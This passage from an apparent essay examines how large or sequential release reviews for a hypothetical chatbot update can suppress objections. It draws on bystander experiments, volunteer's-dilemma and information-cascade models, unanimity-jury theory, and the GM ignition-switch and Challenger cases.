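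Widder and colleagues warn against generalising from so few people. Their sample also probably over-represents teams that talk openly. All four teams already had a history of discussing AI ethics, and many other teams the researchers approached were reluctant to take part because their work was sensitive.

In *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, a theoretical paper with no new field data, Gogoll (2026) argues that encouraging people to speak would not be enough even if it worked. He starts from the fact that the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know in detail how the system behaves, and managers, who know who will use it and under what conditions. A developer may also not realise that what she knows raises an ethical issue. Gogoll's example is a cache, a temporary store of data, that keeps users' information for 72 hours after they delete it. The developer sees this as an ordinary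 engineering trade-off, so she has no concern to withhold. She is therefore not silent by the definitions used earlier, but the decision-maker is as uninformed as if she were.

Gogoll expects the developer to face a third obstacle if she sees the problem and reports it. Colleagues trust her on how the cache works but not necessarily on what it means for privacy. Her single judgement gets "disaggregated, reframed, deferred, or dismissed". The engineers receive a question about storage, and the privacy team receives a general remark without the technical detail that made it worrying. Gogoll maintains that each of the three obstacles can by itself keep the knowledge from reaching the decision, so he expects ethics training, review boards or reporting channels to fail when a company introduces only one of them. He supports this strong claim with a formal model and other people's case studies.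 It is easier to accept the weaker claim that a developer whose reports are repeatedly treated as storage questions for someone else will eventually conclude that reporting is futile. In Rosen's summary of the research, employees similarly speak up less after managers reject their ideas, although a considerate explanation softens the effect.

Dividing up work can also lead people to think a concern is not theirs to raise. One man in the study by Widder and colleagues said that ethical questions weren't his job, because a specialist committee and a member of his team dealt with them: "we have people that do that". Others at his company thought this attitude was a serious problem. Gogoll cites research by David Widder and Dawn Nafus, who found that engineers working on one module of an AI system recognised harms in principle but tended to place responsibility for them with another team, or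 with whoever supplies or uses their part.

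## Why more reviewers can mean fewer objections

Adding an eleventh reviewer to the ten who sign off on the invented chatbot update could reduce the chance that anyone objects to a faulty version. The first ten still know what they knew before, but they may be less likely to act on it. A tester who believes that many colleagues have noticed the same problem may leave it to them to object, and they may be relying on her in the same way.

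The argument for expecting this in large reviews has four premises:

1. Objecting costs the person who does it.
2. Everyone shares the benefit of preventing a bad release, whoever made the objection.
3. Each reviewer knows that others could object instead.
4. Nobody has the particular job of objecting.

If all four are true, every reviewer wants somebody to object but would prefer it to be a colleague. Psychologists call the result *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each person feels less duty to act because others could. On this argument, past some number, each added reviewer raises the chance that nobody objects.

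The premises do not hold for every kind of fault. A tester whose job is to file bug reports loses little by filing one more, and a lawyer who is the only person checking for legal problems can't assume that someone else will raise them. The premises fit best when a doubt is outside every reviewer's field and has no test result behind it, such as the tester's impression that the new model behaves oddly.

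The conclusion also requires evidence that larger groups raise fewer objections in total, not just fewer per person. A larger group has more people who could object, so each could speak up less often while the group as a whole objects as often as before. Adding reviewers does harm only if the drop in objections per person outweighs the increase in the number of people.

### A seizure over the intercom

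*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) reports the classic experiment on diffusion of responsibility. New York University students each sat alone in a small room and talked to other students over an intercom, supposedly about the problems of college life. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the experimenter claimed not to be listening. The other voices were recordings. One of them mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. The researchers timed how long each participant took to leave the room and tell someone.

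They varied how many other people the participant thought could hear the seizure.

| Onlookers, counting the participant | Participants tested | Reported it before the fit ended | Time to report | Chance that at least one onlooker reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The third column is the famous result, and it strongly supports the claim about individuals. The last column uses a formula from the same paper by Darley and Latané. If each of n onlookers independently reports the seizure with probability P, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. On these figures, a group of five hesitant onlookers is about as likely to get help as one onlooker alone. So the experiment does not show that a larger group leaves the victim worse off by the end of the fit.

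But the larger group was slower. Within 45 seconds, the victim had about a 50% chance of getting help from a lone onlooker and no chance from a group of five. Such a delay matters in a release review if the launch meeting takes place while everyone is still waiting for someone else to raise the problem.

The participants who did nothing were not indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these participants had never decided against helping, and were still torn between guilt and the fear of making fools of themselves by overreacting. Participants said afterwards that they had known other people were listening but that this had not affected what they did. The results suggest otherwise, so a company shouldn't put much trust in its reviewers' answers if it asks them whether a long list of signatories affects them.

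The smallest and largest groups each had only 13 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A seizure is also much easier to recognise than a fault in a chatbot, and nobody in the experiment risked losing a promotion by leaving the room.

### Open secrets at work

Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019), in *The voice bystander effect*, looked for the same pattern among employees. They wanted to explain how managers can remain unaware of something that everyone under them knows. They hypothesised that the more widely a piece of information is known among employees, the less any one of them feels the need to pass it on.

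Maryland Smith (2019), the business school of the University of Maryland, summarises three studies that tested whether people keep quiet about problems they think others already know about. The first surveyed 132 employees of a large electronics company, along with their managers, and found that people were less willing to speak up about problems they considered open secrets. The other two were experiments, one with 163 undergraduates and the other with 440 working adults. The effect remained in all three after the researchers controlled for how safe people felt and whether they thought speaking up would help. An employee may therefore feel safe, expect her manager to listen, and still say nothing because she assumes he has already heard about the problem.

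Because two of the studies were experiments, this is better evidence of cause and effect than most research on silence. But like the seizure experiment, it is about each person's willingness to speak. The manager is still very likely to find out about a problem if twenty people know about it, even if each is half as willing to mention it as a lone witness would be.

The finding helps to show which extra reviewers are risky. The risk depends on how many people the tester thinks have seen the same thing. If the company adds a second lawyer, the tester has no reason to expect him to notice odd behaviour in conversation. But a third tester will be talking to the same model, so the two already there may feel less need to speak up. The tester can also misjudge what colleagues know. If she wrongly thinks the safety specialist has also spent a week talking to the new version, she will treat what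 only she has noticed as common knowledge.

There is also evidence of an effect in the other direction. *Every voice has its bright and dark sides* used an experiment and a study that questioned people repeatedly in their daily lives to examine employees who see a colleague speak up. The observers tended to feel inspired, which prompted them to speak up themselves. A large group has more people who might follow a first objector, but they can only do so if someone objects and they hear about it. Reviewers who fill in separate forms may never learn that anyone else had a doubt.

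### The volunteer's dilemma

The economist Mancur Olson held that larger groups do worse at providing anything that benefits all their members. *Let George Do It* quotes his 1965 statement of the idea and presents the sociologist Andreas Diekmann's later model of it. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) connected the model to Darley and Latané's findings. The model gives an exact account of the trade-off between having more people who could speak up and each person being less likely to do so.

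Suppose N reviewers all see the same fault. If at least one of them objects, the company fixes it and every reviewer gains U. Each reviewer who objects loses K, which is smaller than U. The reviewers decide at the same time, without consulting each other.

A lone reviewer will always object, because she gains U − K by doing so and nothing otherwise. When there are N reviewers, let q be the probability that any one of the others stays silent. If she objects, she gets U − K for certain. If she stays silent, she gets U unless all N − 1 others also stay silent, so on average she gets U(1 − q^(N−1)).

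If her colleagues are very likely to object, she does better to leave it to them, and if they are very unlikely to, she does better to object herself. The group is in balance when the two options are worth the same:

U − K = U(1 − q^(N−1))

Cancelling U on both sides and rearranging gives q^(N−1) = K/U, so

q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1))

All N people stay silent with probability q^N, which equals (K/U)^(N/(N−1)). The results below assume that a person who objects loses a quarter of what each person gains (K/U = 1/4).

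| Reviewers who see the fault | Chance that each stays silent | Chance that all stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 5 | 71% | 18% |
| 10 | 86% | 21% |
| 20 | 93% | 23% |

In this model, adding reviewers makes each one more likely to stay silent, and their larger number never makes up for this. As N grows, the chance that all stay silent rises towards K/U, here 25%, but never exceeds it. Most of the increase comes from the first few additions, when a reviewer who knew that only she could object gains a few colleagues who also could.

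The ceiling depends on how good the evidence is. K corresponds to C, and U to pqB, in the earlier condition for speaking up, pqB > C. (The q in that condition is unrelated to the q in this section.) The tester had a 6% chance of preventing a bad release with only a vague impression, and would have had a 72% chance with a failed test. Suppose preventing a bad release is worth 20 times the trouble of speaking up. Then K/U is 0.83 for the vague impression and 0.07 for the failed test. Both ratios are below 1, so she would object in either case if she were the only reviewer. If all the reviewers share the vague impression, the chance that nobody mentions it is 69% with two reviewers and 82% with ten. If they all know about the failed test, the chance is 0.5% with two reviewers and 5% with ten.

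A long list of reviewers has little effect on objections backed by strong evidence, but it can nearly eliminate those based on a hunch. This follows from the model's arithmetic, and I know of no experiment that has tested it on release decisions.

### When only some reviewers notice

In the model so far, every reviewer sees the fault. Suppose instead that each one independently notices it with probability 0.3, and that only those who notice it can object. The cost of objecting is still a quarter of the benefit. These numbers are illustrative.

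| Reviewers | Chance that someone who notices will object | Chance that nobody objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 70% |
| 2 | 100% | 49% |
| 4 | 100% | 24% |
| 5 | 98% | 18% |
| 10 | 48% | 21% |
| 20 | 23% | 23% |

In small groups, a reviewer who notices the fault may well be the only one who has. With four reviewers, there is a 34% chance (0.7³) that the other three have all missed it. This is above the 25% at which staying silent becomes as attractive as objecting, so she always objects, and up to that size each added reviewer makes the review safer. With five reviewers, the chance that the others have all missed it falls to 24%, and she sometimes stays silent. As the group grows further, reviewers who notice the fault stay silent more often, which slightly outweighs the gain from having more people looking.

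The curve therefore falls steeply and then rises slowly. Twenty reviewers do a little worse than five, about as well as four, and far better than one. The case for small reviews is stronger if objecting has a higher cost. When the cost is 60% of the benefit, the chance that nobody objects is lowest with three reviewers, at 46%, and reaches 58% with twenty. Even then, a single reviewer does worst. In this version of the model, a third reviewer adds protection but a fifteenth does not.

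Diekmann's model makes strong assumptions about how people think, and experiments don't support it very well. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had people play the game once, in groups of 3 to about 100. The effect of group size on individual volunteering changed direction within that range, whereas the formula predicts a steady decline. A higher cost reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups. If people in large groups volunteer more readily than the formula predicts, a large group will usually contain somebody who speaks up.

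Other theorists have changed the assumptions. In *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, Guha (2020) supposed that some players dislike situations in which they can't tell the odds. In small groups, adding people may still make success less likely, but larger groups contain some people who always volunteer, so success becomes certain. Many testing teams probably have a member who files the awkward report every time. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) assumes that the cost of volunteering falls as more people volunteer. If that cost is low enough to begin with, a larger group may be more likely to succeed. A falling cost seems realistic for objections, because four people are harder to dismiss as troublemakers than one.

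Diekmann (1993) points out that the model also has N solutions in which one player always volunteers and the rest never do, but that a group usually can't reach one of these without coordinating. A company can coordinate in advance by making one reviewer responsible for objecting. The argument that more reviewers can mean fewer objections then no longer applies, because it assumes that objecting is nobody's job.

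### When one refusal can stop the release

A reviewer in Diekmann's game is sure that the product is faulty and hopes that someone else will say so. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) found a reason for doubters to stay quiet even when they would lose nothing by objecting and are not afraid to. They wrote about juries that must be unanimous to convict. Release is like conviction when every reviewer must approve it, since a single refusal prevents it.

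Suppose that half of all versions are faulty, that each of ten reviewers privately forms an impression that is right 70% of the time, and that any one refusal stops the release. One reviewer thinks the version is faulty. Her vote affects the outcome only if the other nine all approve. If those nine are going by their own impressions, then all nine impressions are favourable. One of the nine cancels hers out, and the other eight bring the odds that the version is sound to (0.7/0.3)⁸, or nearly 900 to 1. She is almost certainly mistaken in the only situation where her refusal would matter, so she should approve.

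But her colleagues can reason in the same way. If doubters routinely approve, nine approvals are no longer much evidence that the version is sound, and she has some reason to trust her doubt again. Feddersen and Pesendorfer solve for the balance point, where doubters approve just often enough that any one of them is indifferent between approving and refusing. In the example, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, their method gives these results:

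| Reviewers who must all approve | Faulty versions released if everyone votes on their own impression | Faulty versions released if they reason about each other | How often a doubter approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 9% | 0% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 14% | 31% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 18% | 58% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 20% | 79% |

The second column follows the same multiplication as the earlier table based on Sah and Stiglitz. The third column gets worse with every reviewer added. The added risk does not bring the company more good releases, because only about half of the sound versions pass in any row of that column. This matches the paper's general result that a unanimity rule can make both kinds of error likely and that convictions of the innocent can increase with jury size.

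Hardly any reviewer will work out the odds, but it is common to assume that if something were really wrong, one of the others would have refused. That assumption is sensible as long as the others aren't making it too. Unlike the volunteer's dilemma, this reasoning doesn't require selfishness, so a reviewer who cares only about making the right decision can still talk herself out of objecting.

### Many judges, and judges who talk

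The best-known argument for consulting many people comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Acemoglu (2017) explains in *Political Economy Lecture 3* that if each juror has some information and votes honestly, the individual errors cancel out in a large enough jury. If reviewers are each right 70% of the time and decide by majority, three of them will be right about 78% of the time, and eleven about 92%.

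In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, majority voting keeps its advantage even when jurors reason about each other, and mistakes become rarer as the jury grows. The problem arises when a large group must agree unanimously. One response is therefore to approve releases by majority, as the Apache Software Foundation does.

However, a majority vote is a poor way to catch some faults. Condorcet's argument holds only if each person has separate evidence of about equal quality. In the chatbot example, one tester spent a week talking to the model, while most of the other reviewers read a page of test scores. Nine people who rely on the same page are closer to one independent judge than to nine, yet under majority rule they would outvote the only person with other evidence. With the power to refuse, she could act on what she knows even if the others disagreed, provided she was willing to use it.

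The other reply is that real reviewers can talk. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's doubter has to guess what her colleagues have seen from their approval alone. If all the reviewers describe their impressions before voting, none of them has to guess. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) shows that honest voting can be stable if jurors communicate first, or if a split vote leads to a mistrial instead of an acquittal. Under those conditions, a unanimity rule avoids errors better than any other rule. In a release pipeline, the equivalent of a mistrial would be another round of testing.

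That reply is convincing when reviewers share what they have seen, but it assumes they are willing to talk, which is in doubt. Feddersen later studied how voting rules affect discussion, and told Chen (2002) that unanimity did not seem to promote it "as well as some people have thought." Even honest, unselfish reviewers need an occasion to talk. If ten people each approve a release by ticking a box in a tracking tool, they have voted without deliberating, which is close to the original model.

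### General Motors' ignition switch

For years General Motors sold small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy bunch of keys could pull the switch out of "run" while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM took 11 years to act on the problem, which affected about 2.6 million cars, according to the *Los Angeles Times' Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that at least 13 deaths had been linked to the switches by June 2014.

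The company's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken so long. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes two committees, CPIT and VAPIR, that considered changes to cars already in production. VAPIR brought together engineers from different vehicle systems so that they would recognise when a problem in one part of a car affected another. In March 2005, engineers presented it with two possible "best solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself.

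Engineers had already taken solutions to two committees in November 2004, with no result, according to *The Vindicator's Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*. *MPR News' Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that the committees kept considering fixes until 2006 and rejected them as too costly. The company instead sent dealers a bulletin asking them to warn customers about heavy key chains. An earlier notice to dealers had mentioned that the car could stall, but the company left the word "stall" out of this bulletin because it might suggest a more serious safety problem.

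Valukas found it very hard to work out who had decided anything. He wrote that the switch "passed through an astonishing number of committees", yet the identity of any actual decision-maker was "impenetrable" (quoted in *NAFUSA's Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report*, 2014). He also wrote that "no single person owned any decision" (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2014), and the committees rarely kept minutes.

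Employees called it the "GM nod" when everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan, then left the room and did nothing. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed outwards at others to indicate that the responsibility lay elsewhere, an example of diffusion of responsibility. The nod is harder to guard against because anyone who did keep minutes would have recorded it as agreement.

The engineers who found the fault reported it and brought proposals, but the company did not reach a decision. The case is therefore mainly an example of diffusion of responsibility among people who could have acted on a warning, and only partly an example of reviewers withholding one. Many retellings lean instead towards treating it as proof that large reviews silence people.

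Ignorance also explains much of the early delay. Valukas (2014) testified to the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* that the engineers knew about the stalling but did not consider it a safety issue, because they did not understand that turning the key also disabled the airbags. They argued about whether a fix was worth the money. Because they saw only an inconvenience, they had no safety concern to withhold. The cross-section of specialists on VAPIR should have remedied this ignorance, but evidently didn't. In the earlier illustration, extra reviewers would add almost nothing if each one's chance of noticing the fault were close to zero. MPR News reports that a Wisconsin state trooper who investigated a fatal Cobalt crash in 2006 diagnosed the problem better than the company's own staff.

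Ignorance is a weaker excuse for what happened later. According to Valukas, staff had begun to notice by 2007 that airbags were failing to inflate in Cobalts. By 2011 they knew there was a pattern and the switch might be the cause, and the company's outside lawyers had warned that it could be liable for punitive damages. The investigation still made little progress. In 2013, an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took some switches apart and found the explanation, but the company took another ten months to order a recall. Over these years many employees knew enough to insist on action, but each could point to somebody else who was looking into it. Valukas wrote that "although everyone had responsibility to fix the problem, nobody took responsibility" (quoted in *Atlanta Black Star's General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*).

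There are reasons to be careful with his account. Valukas's law firm already worked for General Motors, and his report cleared the chief executive and the general counsel. In its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, accused him of doing "damage control" and of interviewing nobody about the choice of that switch in 2001. An account in which committees leave no one clearly responsible is fairly convenient for senior executives. Even so, General Motors' *GM Receives Extremely 'Thorough,' 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Valukas Report* (2014) announced that 15 employees had left and that the company had disciplined five more.

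The committees also had nothing to do with the original mistake. A single engineer approved the switch, although it was far below the company's own specification, and the Cobalt investigators did not learn this until 2013. In 2006 he authorised a stronger switch but kept the old part number, so investigators spent years wondering why accident figures differed so much between cars from before the 2008 model year and later ones. When safety engineers asked him, he said he had never changed the part. Fortune (2014) reports that he knew he was violating long-established engineering standards. Having one more person check the part number in 2006 could have saved the investigators years.

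## How successive approvals shift the burden of proof

Reviewers in a release pipeline mostly act one after another. In a hypothetical chatbot update, the legal reviewer acts after the engineers and testers have signed off, and he can see their approvals but usually not their doubts. Refusing means contradicting several colleagues, so he is likely to want stronger evidence to refuse than they would have needed.

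The *burden of proof* is the duty to provide evidence that a product is safe or that it is unsafe. It matters most when there is little evidence, because whoever has the burden then loses. In most pipelines, the burden starts with the people who want to release, but it can shift to the people who want to stop the release, even if no one decides that it should.

### An information cascade

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that informational cascades can form among people who all reason correctly. In a cascade, a person who has watched others decide does best to copy them, whatever her own information.

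Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each reviewer forms a private impression that is right two times in three, and sees the earlier reviewers' decisions but not their impressions. She approves the product if she thinks it is more likely safe than unsafe, and follows her own impression if the two seem equally likely.

The first reviewer has only her own impression to go on, so if she approves, the second reviewer knows that her impression was good. If his is bad, the two cancel out, and he follows his own and refuses. Two approvals therefore mean two good impressions, which put the odds that the product is safe at 4 to 1. If the third reviewer has a bad impression, it halves those odds to 2 to 1, but she still thinks the product is probably safe and approves. She would also have approved with a good impression, so the fourth reviewer learns nothing from her approval.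 He and everyone after him are in the same position as the third reviewer, and they approve whatever their own impressions.

Ten approvals then provide no more evidence than the first two. A head of product who mistook them for ten independent judgements would put the odds that the product is safe at 1,024 to 1. The true odds are still 4 to 1, which leaves a one-in-five chance that it is unsafe.

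An unsafe product gets past the first two reviewers only if both their impressions are wrong, which happens one time in nine. If any refusal stops the release, ten reviewers still let through one unsafe product in nine. If all ten had relied on their own impressions, they would have let through about one unsafe product in 59,000, but would also have stopped 98% of the safe ones. If undecided reviewers toss a coin, as in the version by Bikhchandani and colleagues, two unsafe products in nine would get through.

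The cascade also shifts the burden of proof, although the company's rules don't change between reviews. The first reviewer refuses approval on any evidence that makes a fault more likely than not. After two approvals, the third needs evidence favouring a fault by 4 to 1, equivalent to two bad impressions, just to bring the odds back to even.

The example treats a wrong approval and a wrong refusal as equally bad. Where a faulty release could hurt people, a reviewer should not approve a product with only a two-in-three chance of being safe, and a cascade would need more approvals to start. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a cascade will start if enough reviewers decide in turn.

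The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the idea in a laboratory in 1997. They randomly chose one of two urns, one holding two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, the other holding one *a* and two *b*. Participants took turns looking at one ball in private and announcing which urn they thought it came from, and they earned money for a correct guess. A guess based on a single ball would be right two times in three. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the order of the draws made one possible, and in some of them participants settled on the wrong urn.

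People are more stubborn than the model assumes, though. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 experiments of this kind and found that the average player went against her own information only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. A perfectly rational player would do so at any odds above even. The figure is open to dispute because Weizsäcker estimated the quality of the players' information from the data, although the experimenters had set it themselves. If it is roughly right, the third reviewer in the example, who faces odds of exactly 2 to 1, could go either way. Her stubbornness would make her somewhat less accurate but help everyone after her, since her decision would again carry some information.

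### How reports soften on the way up

In the cascade model, later reviewers at least see the earlier decisions as they were made, but in a company they often see a summary written by someone else.

The best-known figures on biased status reports come from a 2007 study by Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace, who examined the records of 56 experienced software project managers. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, the managers wrote biased reports 60% of the time, and the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. If the ratio were exactly two to one, 40% of reports would be too optimistic, 20% too pessimistic and 40% accurate.

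Many firms grade projects red, amber or green. Suppose a project is red and three people pass on its status in turn. Each person moves it one colour towards green 40% of the time and one colour towards red 20% of the time, unless it is already at that end of the scale.

| Status after | Red | Amber | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Two reports | 44% | 40% | 16% |
| Three reports | 34% | 37% | 29% |

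A project in serious trouble is then nearly as likely to reach the top rated green as rated red, although nobody in the chain has changed its rating by more than one colour. The study did not follow reports through several levels, so the last two rows are only an illustration. People higher up may correct for the optimism they expect, or add more of their own.

People soften their reports partly because of the mum effect, a reluctance to pass on bad news. *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) connects this effect to software projects that run out of control. Employees were also less likely to report a problem if they believed there was still time to fix it, according to research described in MIT Sloan Management Review. Project managers wrote more optimistic reports when the executive receiving them had power over their careers. One interviewee said that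 telling an executive vice-president to end a project he had championed for years would probably be "career suicide".

Anandasivam and Premm surveyed 91 professionals who had worked on systems for government agencies and found more bias in projects that were large, important and poorly controlled. Large and important projects are also likely to have the most levels between the people doing the work and the people making the decision.

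HealthCare.gov, the American government's health insurance website, shows how widely two accounts of one project can differ. An outside consultancy gave a clear warning in late March 2013, and some senior White House officials reportedly heard about it in April. Some lawmakers said Congress was still being told in September that the project was on track. The site opened on 1 October after a severely shortened test schedule, and users found it very hard to use. Because the warning did reach senior levels, the softening of bad news as it was passed on explains only what Congress heard.

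### What a launch date does to the burden of proof

A reviewer who doubts a product has to compare two losses. Let P be the chance that the product is faulty, L the loss from releasing a faulty product, and D the loss from a delay long enough to find and fix the fault. Holding the product back is worthwhile if P × L is greater than D, that is, if P is greater than D/L.

Before a company has announced a release date, delaying an update does it little harm. If a delay would mean a loss of 1 unit and a faulty release a loss of 20, the company should hold the update back whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 5%. Those who want to release it have to show that it is at least 95% likely to be sound. Once the company has bought advertising and promised the update to its partners, the loss from a delay might be 10 units. The threshold then rises to 50%, and those who want a delay have to show that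 a fault is more likely than not. A tester's estimate of a 30% chance of a serious fault would therefore justify a delay before the company made these commitments, but not afterwards.

This much is reasonable, because a late delay has a real cost. People make a mistake when they also count money they have already spent. A company that has spent 4 on building the update cannot recover it by releasing a faulty version, but managers may feel that a delay would waste it. If they add the 4 to the cost of delay, the threshold rises to 70%. Researchers who study failing software projects call this tendency to keep going *escalation*.

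A deadline also limits testing, since an objector who raises a doubt a month before launch can run an experiment, but on the last evening she has only her impression. She therefore faces the heaviest burden of proof when she has the least opportunity to meet it. One way to keep the burden on the developer is to require a safety case, which is a written argument that the product is safe. Some AI companies have begun to adopt safety cases.

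### Normalisation of deviance

The burden of proof can also shift over years, from one release to the next. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called one form of this *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up in January 1986. A group notices a departure from how the design should perform, examines it, decides that the risk is acceptable and goes ahead. When nothing bad happens, the group comes to expect that departure, and a slightly larger one then raises concern only if it looks alarming by comparison.

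The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The designers expected no gas to reach the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and that the second ring would hold if the first failed. When erosion appeared again, they could compare it with damage that earlier flights had survived. In 1985 NASA formally made the problem a constraint on launches, then waived it for each flight that followed.

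The 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described a similar progression. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, first failed to recognise the joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

A run of successful flights is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. If the joint had a 4% chance of failing on each flight, the chance of it surviving all 24 flights before Challenger's last would still have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. Those flights also had not tested the joint in cold like that forecast for the morning of 28 January.

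### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the evening before the launch, more than thirty engineers and managers joined a conference call linking Thiokol's plant in Utah, the launch site in Florida, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, NASA planned to launch at 9.38 the next morning with seven people aboard. Thiokol's engineers expected the O-rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C) by then. They feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to spring into place and seal the joint in the first moments after ignition.

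The Thiokol engineers' main evidence came from the coldest launch so far, in January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C). Afterwards Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, found thick black soot behind a ring that should have kept the gas out. They also had laboratory results showing that cold rubber recovered its shape more slowly. Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F.

NASA's managers at Marshall questioned whether temperature explained the leaks, because gas had also passed a ring on a flight whose rings had been at 75°F. Boisjoly said that the soot had been much worse on the cold flight, but he could not quantify the danger when they asked him to. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, objected to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said the recommendation appalled him,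 but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

The engineers had stronger evidence than they presented. They discussed the flights with leaks but did not compare them with the flights without damage. On all four flights with rings colder than 65°F, heat or gas had damaged a ring in one of these joints. Of the twenty or so warmer flights, only three had such damage. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be below 0.5%. The right comparison and the right dividing line are much easier to pick out after an accident. But anyone who had to show that the cold was safe would have had good reason to ask about the undamaged flights.

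Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk in private and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued again against the launch and stopped when they saw that they were not persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Three of the four managers were ready to launch. The fourth was Robert Lund, the head of engineering, and Mason told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Mason did not ask the engineers to vote.

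When the line reopened, Thiokol said that its data were inconclusive and that it now recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The engineers in Utah still opposed the launch, but NASA's managers took the silence as agreement. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, refused to sign the new recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it. McDonald kept arguing against the launch after the call.

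Boisjoly and Lund both later testified that the usual burden of proof had been reversed. At earlier reviews they had needed to show that the boosters were ready to fly, but that night they found themselves trying to prove that the boosters would fail. The inconclusive data could not prove this, nor could they show that a launch at 29°F was safe, so under the usual rule the shuttle would have stayed on the ground.

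More senior NASA officials, who had not taken part in the call, made the final decision. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that they did not know about the recent problems with the O-rings, Thiokol's first written recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. They also did not clearly understand the concern about ice on the launch pad raised by Rockwell, which built the orbiter. Rockwell's managers had told NASA that they could not give an assurance that a launch was safe. If the contractor has to prove safety, that statement amounts to a refusal, but NASA did not treat it as one. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died.

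The commission thought these officials would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts. It made that judgement after the accident, and the managers at Marshall, who knew most of the same facts, had wanted to go ahead. But if the officials higher up had been told everything, they would have heard a flat recommendation against launching, which was no longer Thiokol's official position by the next morning.

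### Vaughan's reading of the decision

Vaughan concluded that the Challenger managers had followed the safety rules. She had begun with something like the view, found in many accounts, that they knowingly broke the rules under pressure to keep to a schedule. NASA's procedures allowed for waivers, and the managers issued them openly. Thiokol's engineers had themselves recommended flying with damaged O-rings many times. Even the failure to tell higher officials about the teleconference was consistent with the reporting rules as she read them, since Thiokol had withdrawn its objection and the matter counted as settled.

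On this reading, NASA's demand for numbers was part of the same pattern. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol had learned to distrust arguments based on observation alone, and Boisjoly was arguing from the colour of soot. Everyone on the call shared that standard, including the people who lost the argument because of it.

Vaughan's account explains why so many competent people accepted the joint for so long, which a story about a few reckless managers does not. It is less convincing about the night before the launch. NASA's practice also required Thiokol to show that the boosters were ready, and the managers departed from that standard. Thiokol also had an important customer to please. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that as the joint problems grew, NASA minimised them in management briefings and reports. "Normalisation" may be too generous a word for what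 the people who wrote those reports were doing.

The two accounts imply different remedies. If managers broke the rules, NASA needed to enforce them, but if managers followed the rules, enforcement would have changed little and new managers would have inherited the same record of accepted damage. Vaughan's reading gained support in 2003, when NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to a kind of damage it had also come to accept.

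### When later stages catch faults

Even in the cascade example, the second approval cuts the share of unsafe products that get through from a third to a ninth. The Thiokol engineers' objection also worked as an approval gate should, holding up the launch for part of an evening before it was overruled at later stages.

Later stages add protection only if they bring independent evidence, such as a new test. The order of the reviewers also matters. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the best-informed person decides first, everyone else copies her and their own information is lost. A better-informed person who comes late is more willing to go against the others and can break a wrong cascade. Many pipelines instead begin with automated tests, whose scores look more reliable than anyone's impression. A tester who thinks the scores are right 80% of the time and that she is right 67% of the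 time will defer to them.

Reviewers also have to pass on the original evidence with the decision. Suppose the last reviewer in the cascade example decides and the earlier ones only give advice, so a refusal from one of them doesn't end the process.

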